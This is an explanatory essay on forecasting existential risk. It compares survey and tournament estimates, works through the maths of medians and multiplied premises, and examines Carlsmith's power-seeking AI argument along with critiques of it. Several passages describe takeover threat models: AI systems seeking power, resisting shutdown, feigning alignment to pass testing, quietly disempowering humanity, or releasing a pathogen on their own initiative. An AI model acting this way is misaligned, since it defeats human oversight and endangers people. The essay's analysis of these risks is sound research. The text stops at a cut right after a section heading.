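Ord's total is close to that of an earlier survey. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, according to a database of estimates compiled by Aird (2020). The median was 5% each for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and for superintelligent AI, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars. It was 0.5% for the biggest nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for the biggest natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. These seven add up to 13.6%, which leaves about 5% for everything else, including other kinds of war.

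Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that the unpacking effect, among other biases, had probably influenced the results they reported. Two of the seven entries were about nanotechnology, and together they received 5.5%, more than AI. Ord gave nanotechnology no entry of its own and assigned only 2% to the group of risks that included it. People may have become less worried about nanotechnology by 2020, but having two entries may also have raised its share in 2008.

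The similar totals are only weak evidence that either is right. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates, and Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the survey. The database also contains very different numbers. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%.

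The forecasting site Metaculus starts with the total instead. Its Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth, first asks whether a global catastrophe will kill at least 10% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. Users then assume that one does and forecast its cause. Finally, they forecast how likely a catastrophe with that cause would be to kill nearly everyone. For AI, the chain rule gives

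P(near-extinction from AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(near-extinction | catastrophe caused by AI)

This order partly protects against the unpacking effect. As long as the shares add up to 100%, listing more causes divides the total more finely without raising it.

Dividing risk by cause also helps explain why a total has changed. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, the Metaculus estimate for a global catastrophe rose from 30% to 38%, while the estimate for one caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The Extinction Tournament*. AI's share of the total rose from 20% to about 40%, and the risk from everything else fell slightly, from 24% to 23%.

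### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and exchanged written arguments to try to change one another's minds.

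For long-term questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000.

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Most of the medians for particular causes are in a piece Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute and in Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In the table, the experts' figure for each cause comes from specialists in that field.

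| Cause, by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

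The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes add up to 88% of their total for catastrophe, but only 47% of their total for extinction. The mismatch is even larger for shorter periods. Their medians for extinction by 2050 from AI, nuclear weapons and non-biological natural causes add up to 0.04%, while their median for the total was 0.3%. The institute did not ask about pathogens for that date, but the superforecasters' figures for pathogens are far too small to account for the difference.

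The experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for AI and 100 times theirs for engineered pathogens. Months of discussion changed few minds. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

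The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out. The institute kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so those figures come from the final survey, which only seven biorisk specialists answered.

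Disagreement about whether advanced AI was coming explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that could fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

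Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If reciprocal scoring identifies good forecasters, this is a reason to favour the lower numbers. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts, so they may simply know what the others think.

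The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, but when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds. The institute later reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* that it had found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. The forecasters' records so far therefore give no reason to prefer either the high estimates or the low ones.

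### Causes that overlap

If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the resulting pandemic would belong under both AI and engineered pandemics. If one country started a nuclear war to stop another from building superintelligent AI, the war would belong under both AI and nuclear war. Adding up the probabilities for each cause would count such catastrophes twice.

In 2024, Samotsvety asked seven of its forecasters how likely each of 16 dangers was to directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Under the group's rules, an event counted in every category it fitted, so an AI-designed bioweapon used in a third world war would count three times. The 16 estimates add up to 98%, but the chance of at least one disaster is lower, partly because the categories overlap. For example, the list includes war (23%) as well as two kinds of war, a third world war (12%)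 and an American civil war (0.9%). Leaving out those two and treating the other 14 dangers as independent gives a 61% chance of at least one disaster. Accounting for the remaining overlaps would lower it further.

Even with an explicit rule, the forecasters were not sure what to count. One put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at 40%. This forecaster thought AI would cause a million deaths in a year with a probability of 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not:

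0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4

or 40%. But the 70% included wars fought with AI. A comment on the war question used the same 40% chance of superintelligence and gave a 60% chance of a sufficiently deadly war with it and about 25% without it, which comes to 39%. The two answers must include many of the same wars. Another comment asked whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category at all. Answers to the AI question ranged from 1% to 40%, and some of that spread may reflect different ideas of what the question covered.

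Overlap may also explain why the tournament's median biorisk expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the narrower questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. They may also have failed to connect their overall estimates with their answers about particular routes.

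### Why medians need not add up

A group's median forecasts for each cause may not sum to its median forecast for total risk, even when every member's own forecasts sum correctly. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different danger, and the dangers do not overlap.

| | AI | War | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
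| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

The medians for the causes add up to 3%, although all three forecasters put the total at 12%. The gap arises without any mistake, because the median for each cause does not reflect the high estimate of the one forecaster who is worried about it.

The medians add up correctly if the same people are the most worried about everything. If the three forecasters gave every cause 1%, 2% and 10%, the medians would be 2% for each cause and 6% for the total. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so the use of medians probably explains only part of the gap in the superforecasters' figures. The rest could come from dangers the institute did not ask about or from inconsistent answers. The experts' column has the further problem that different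 people supplied each row.

Averages always add up if each person's forecasts do, but a few extreme answers can dominate them. In July 2019, the median Metaculus forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the average was 8%.

### How much to leave for everything else

The residual category can easily be too small. People who saw a shortened fault tree for a car underestimated "all other problems", and a list of existential risks may have the same effect on its readers. Forecasters also probably need to leave plenty of room for risks they can't foresee. A list drawn up in 1920 would probably have omitted AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons, which together account for more than 13 of the 19 percentage points in Ord's table.

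But ignorance alone does not justify a high probability. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

Samotsvety's forecasters gave "the unexpected" 21%, nearly as much as war. One of them found it funny that this was among their highest estimates after they had tried so hard to list everything. Another first thought an unlisted cause was extremely likely to kill a million people in a year, but then looked up the world's leading causes of death and found that only about ten kill that many, all of them diseases. Forecasters can't check estimates of extinction this way.

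The tournament had no category for other causes. The superforecasters' estimate of total risk exceeded the sum of their estimates for the named causes by 0.53 percentage points, which is more than that sum itself. This gap doesn't measure the risk they assigned to unlisted causes, because it also reflects the problem with adding medians and any inconsistency in their answers.

### Using the numbers

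Tables like these are mostly used to rank dangers and decide where to spend money and effort. The rankings can be correct even if the probabilities are inaccurate. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the final survey. The two groups thus mostly agreed about priorities, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

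Even the order of the risks depends on whether the forecaster counts catastrophes or extinctions. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Ord and the superforecasters agree only loosely on the ratios between the risks, though Hadshar writes that they agree on them. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, compared with five times for the superforecasters. He rated engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters put them at about a seventh of the nuclear risk.

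The estimate for the top-ranked risk is also especially likely to be too high. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one danger will almost certainly be estimated at 10% and rank first only because of that error.

People dividing a budget also need to know how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk, which the table does not show. Williams adds that the participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A forecaster may therefore give a low estimate because they expect governments to act, and such an estimate does not show that action is unnecessary.

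The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard such estimates for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. Astronomers have data and physics for asteroid impacts, but forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events and no accepted theory. In the tournament, the 75th percentile answer among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile answer among superforecasters.

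They argue that a good forecasting record would not help much either, because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the first was better. That number assumes the questions cover all probabilities evenly, and a test using only rare events would need far fewer. But even that test would only show that someone was good at forecasting rare events other than existential catastrophes.

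Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these forecasts as research. They worry that officials might use them to justify restricting AI development, and they think a democratic government owes the people it restricts a better reason than a guess. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse, and that governments should check that their policies would work if the risk were high. Refusing to give a number does not avoid estimating the risk, since "negligible" is also an estimate, and a less precise one. But this reply supports stating probabilities more than it supports trusting them. A government that took it seriously would test each policy against risks of both 0.4% and 10%, and would examine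 the estimates more closely only if the results differed.

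## Carlsmith's six premises on power-seeking AI

Ord gave unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, but his table does not break that figure into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did so for one kind of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities. A dozen reviewers and a group of superforecasters later assessed the same argument, most of them premise by premise, so readers can see which premises they disagree about.

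### The premises and their probabilities

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. More power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with a flawed objective would have a reason to seek power and to resist attempts to stop it.

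| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
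| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the 65% for the first premise from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

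Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. Developers train AI systems to behave well, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives the systems acquire. On the other hand, fifty years is a long time to make progress, and ordinary testing should expose many faulty systems. A system might pass the tests by pretending to share its developers' aims, but only if it wanted to be released and nobody noticed the deception.

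Carlsmith expected smaller incidents, or "warning shots", to come before a trillion-dollar disaster. He still gave the fourth premise 65%, because he doubted that countries would coordinate well and thought that less responsible developers would put pressure on the rest. The fourth premise requires only a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the fifth requires a far larger failure. The sixth is partly an ethical question, since a future run by AI systems might have some value, and Carlsmith admitted he had not thought about it much.

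In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 78% would bring the estimate to 10%, as would combinations of smaller changes. Readers can also update the list themselves. For example, a reader who now considers the first two premises certain can set both to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's original estimate to 9.9%.

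### His own doubts about the method

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations seemed important at the time. He also suspected that predictions as specific as this one are usually wrong, often in ways the forecaster never considered. The people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

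The 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes of this kind before 2070, because one could still happen if a premise were false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people misusing systems that obey them.

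He worried, too, that the result might depend on the number of premises. If people avoid very high probabilities, every extra premise lowers the product, even when it is almost certain to be true given the others. He therefore wrote a version with only three premises. The first is the same as before, the second is that alignment is much harder in the sense of premise 3, and the third is that misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. This gives

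0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.046

or 4.6%, nearly the same as before. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith had got used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. They are not perfectly consistent even so. The short version no longer requires strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high as the original 5.1%.

A short list can also mislead by hiding how many things must happen. Someone might casually give the last of the three premises 50% without noticing that it requires serious damage, loss of control and a bad result. If each of those had a conditional probability of 60%, the premise's probability would be only 22%.

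### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued five years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

The main error is to multiply the stages' probabilities without estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know to make this assumption revise their views too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing one.

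People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. Suppose an outcome needs ten stages, each with a true conditional probability of 99%. The outcome has a probability of 90%. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 90% gets 35%, although no single answer looks unreasonable. A forecaster who wants a low number can add more stages.

Lastly, a list may leave out other routes to the same outcome. Multiplying the probabilities of its stages then gives the probability of one route, which the forecaster mistakes for the probability of the outcome.

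Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver's forecast for Trump's nomination, which gave him a 50% chance of passing each of six stages. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky reckoned that this meant about 90% for the fifth stage and 80% for the sixth, figures that would have sounded overconfident a few months earlier. The comparison is fair because Silver's figures for the last two stages already assumed that Trump had passed the first four. Yudkowsky did not think that missing routes were critical to this mistake.

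Yudkowsky considered another case much worse. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works by dividing it into about 30 steps. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them. One of Yudkowsky's readers explained how dependence between the steps could distort the result. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that everything up to and including long-term storage would go well. If it did, one plausible reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody would develop a way to revive people. Other readers found no obvious errors in Kaufman's list and complained that Yudkowsky had not identified any.

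Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same criticism of Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1/2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares feared that it came mostly from dividing the question into steps.

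Carlsmith's two versions gave almost the same answer, though under Soares's rule they should differ eightfold. But Carlsmith had tried to make them agree. When Soares tested himself, his quick estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem that holds for any number of stages. If a chain gives the wrong probability for an outcome, either some of the conditional probabilities are wrong or some of the stages are not required. Several of Yudkowsky's readers therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which they thought let critics dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding a mistake in it. One reader recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, had used such chains all the time.

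Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecaster should consider the parts of such a prediction separately. He thought the skill lies in dividing a prediction where its real uncertainties are. If one hidden factor affects several stages, the forecaster should give that factor its own probability. For example, Silver could have started by asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

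For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the speed of progress and the general competence of governments and developers might be hidden factors of this sort. He thought the technical difficulty of alignment was probably not closely connected with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. If so, multiplying the probabilities of those parts separately introduces little error. But a forecaster's beliefs about them may still be connected, because someone who learns that Yudkowsky was right about one has a reason to trust him more about the others.

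### Listing what survival requires

Soares gave Carlsmith's three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought this result was somewhat too low. He attributed most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected.

He also thought Carlsmith had made a list for the wrong outcome. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe needs every premise to be true, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. Soares thought it was survival that needed several things to go right. As an example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

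0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225

That leaves a 77.5% risk of catastrophe. The numbers were not Soares's own estimates. He wanted forecasters to write one list for catastrophe and another for survival, then reconcile the two, because an outcome tends to look less likely when its list is long.

Carlsmith found this helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If the chance of survival were 30% when at least one condition was missing, the total chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about double the original 22.5%. Neither list settles the question by itself, since a condition on either one may be helpful but not required.

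A disagreement about warning shots lay behind the dispute about format. Soares expected few, because he thought an AI system that could do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warning it got, pointing out that COVID-19 had cost about $10 trillion and governments had still not stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, but he noted that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people and the world barely managed to stop it, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. But he agreed that a disaster on the scale of the fourth premise might make the fifth more likely than he had estimated, and he was considering changing his figure.

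Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at 30%, made a related criticism of the framing. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions that make winning likely instead of just trying not to lose. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down, and AI systems too weak to be dangerous help find and stop dangerous ones. Lifland thought that forecasters who don't ask how humanity would reach a safe position will picture one AI system, or one group of them, ask whether it takes over, and overlook how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

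Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where nobody releases such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would involve too many other issues, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

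### Which premises people disagree about

Open Philanthropy funded Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to have superforecasters assess the six premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table shows their median forecasts alongside the figures from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who gave a number for every premise. The last column shows the overall probability each person or group stated, which they may not have calculated from the premises.

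| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
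| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
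| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

The third and fifth premises account for most of the spread. David Thorstad's overall estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his figures for these two premises account for a factor of 32,000. Soares's overall estimate is 13 times higher than Carlsmith's, and the same two premises account for a factor of more than five. Apart from Thorstad, the reviewers disagreed much less about whether people would want to build such systems. The reviewers' dates for advanced AI varied, but the highest figure for the first premise is less than four times the lowest.

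The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures give a 42% chance that people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and face a hard alignment problem, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's. For the last three premises together, their figures multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. The largest gap is in the fifth premise, where their probability is an eighth of his. They expected the technical problem to be serious but thought that people would contain the damage.

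Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much their track record should count on a question about 2070. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise because he saw it largely as a matter of ethics. The disagreement remains without that premise, since the superforecasters' medians for the first five multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.4%.

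Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Participants in a later workshop thought the premise about trillion-dollar damage fitted poorly with a quiet takeover, in which people willingly hand power to AI systems that seem trustworthy and nothing looks like damage until it is too late. They also found it hard to judge the later premises conditional on the earlier ones. The third premise can be true even if some AI systems are well behaved and might help people stop the others, so a forecaster has to average over worlds with and without such help.

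### Products and direct answers

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median probability that all six are true was 1%. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this gap, but multiplying medians could also explain it.

This second explanation can't apply to a single person. Daniel Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares's six figures multiply to 69%, and he thought the risk was over 77%. Part of these gaps may come from routes outside the six premises. Both men had also raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection, so they had a reason to distrust the result of multiplying their own figures. The other reviewers' totals are all close to the products of their figures, but this is little evidence that the method is accurate, because several of them may have got their totals by multiplying.

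The superforecasters also answered two related questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least

0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024

or 2.4%. The later deadline and the broader question could explain why this is higher than their 1%. It is harder to square with 0.2%, which would mean that nearly all the danger came after 2070 or by routes outside Carlsmith's premises. Their 40% is also only half their figure for the first premise. The two questions defined advanced AI differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differed enough to justify that gap.

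### Replacing each number with a range

A forecaster who says 40% may consider anything from 10% to 80% reasonable. Two projects tried to include this uncertainty by giving each premise a probability distribution instead of a single number.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for modelling decisions. For each premise, it fitted a curve to the spread of the reviewers' answers. It then repeatedly drew a random value from each curve and multiplied the six values. Half of the results were below 1%, and a tenth were above 15%. In another run, the modellers centred the curves on Carlsmith's own figures and gradually widened them. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed.

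In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used the same kind of calculation to reach a much bolder conclusion, that we probably live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. The essay used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, whose answers gave an 18.7% risk when treated as certain. Bates built 5,000 simulated forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds to get a best estimate of 1.6%.

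To see why the median falls but the mean does not, suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are then 64 equally likely combinations.

| Premises at 90% | Combinations | Product | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% | 1.5% |
| 0 to 2 | 22 | 0.0081% or less | 0.1% |

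The mean of the 64 products is 1.6%, the same result a forecaster would get by giving each premise its average probability of 50%. The median is 0.073%, about 21 times lower. One low value makes the whole product small, and high values elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%. A few high-risk combinations therefore account for nearly all of the mean.

The mean is the right figure for someone who wants to know the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a person thinks there is a 51% chance that the risk is 1% and a 49% chance that it is 80%. The median is 1%, but the overall probability is 0.51 × 1% + 0.49 × 80%, or about 40%, so planning for a 1% risk would be a serious mistake.

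Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations. The Analytica modellers explained why the method gives a real result for that question but not for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to estimate the chance that our galaxy contains no other detectable civilisation, which depends on how often the product of their factors is extremely low. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe depends on the mean of the products, and greater uncertainty about independent premises does not change that mean.

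The direction of the effect also depends on how the forecaster frames the argument. If the list sets out what survival requires, wider ranges lower the median chance of survival and so raise the median risk, even though being less sure of the inputs can't both raise and lower the actual risk.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds for combining different people's opinions. But most of Bates's 5,000 forecasts aren't any one person's opinion, because a single forecast might combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment.

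This mixing lowers the mean as well when the same people are pessimistic about several premises. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if X tends to be high when Y is. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. Multiplying each of the ten reviewers' answers together, using the table above, and then averaging the results gives 17%. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives 7.6%. Bates acknowledged that the method can't handle correlated answers.

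The simulations may be more useful for choosing what to study. Bates compared simulations that gave a low total risk with those that gave a high one, and concluded that research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI would help most in determining which kind of world we live in. This is Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which he and the superforecasters disagreed most. Self-described experts in Bates's survey put the chance that people would fail to contain such a system at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at about one in two. The two groups largely agreed on the other steps.

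## The ten-step argument against transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote in 2023 for an Open Philanthropy contest about existential risk from AI, divides the question into ten steps and arrives at a probability of 0.4%. Carlsmith gave 65% to his first premise, that by 2070 people will be able to build the sort of AI he worried about, but the paper sets a higher bar for the AI and an earlier deadline. The 0.4% is the probability of AI of this kind, not of a catastrophe, so a catastrophe that requires such AI can have at most a 0.4% chance of happening by 2043.

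### The definition and the steps

The contest asked about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work for roughly what a human costs or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost at $25 an hour or less. The definition excludes an AI that costs $1,000 an hour, even if it outperforms everyone at everything, and a cheap AI that is very bad at many common jobs. It includes manual work, so the AI also needs robots.

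| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
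| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the ten probabilities is extreme. Their geometric mean is 58%, and their product is tiny because there are so many of them. The next table shows how quickly the product falls as a list gets longer.

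| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Few people could say whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 80% or 95%, yet using 95% instead of 80% for each of ten steps raises the final probability more than fivefold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own numbers and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10%, which requires an average of about 79% per step. They admitted this difficulty was "by construction".

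### Learning faster than humans

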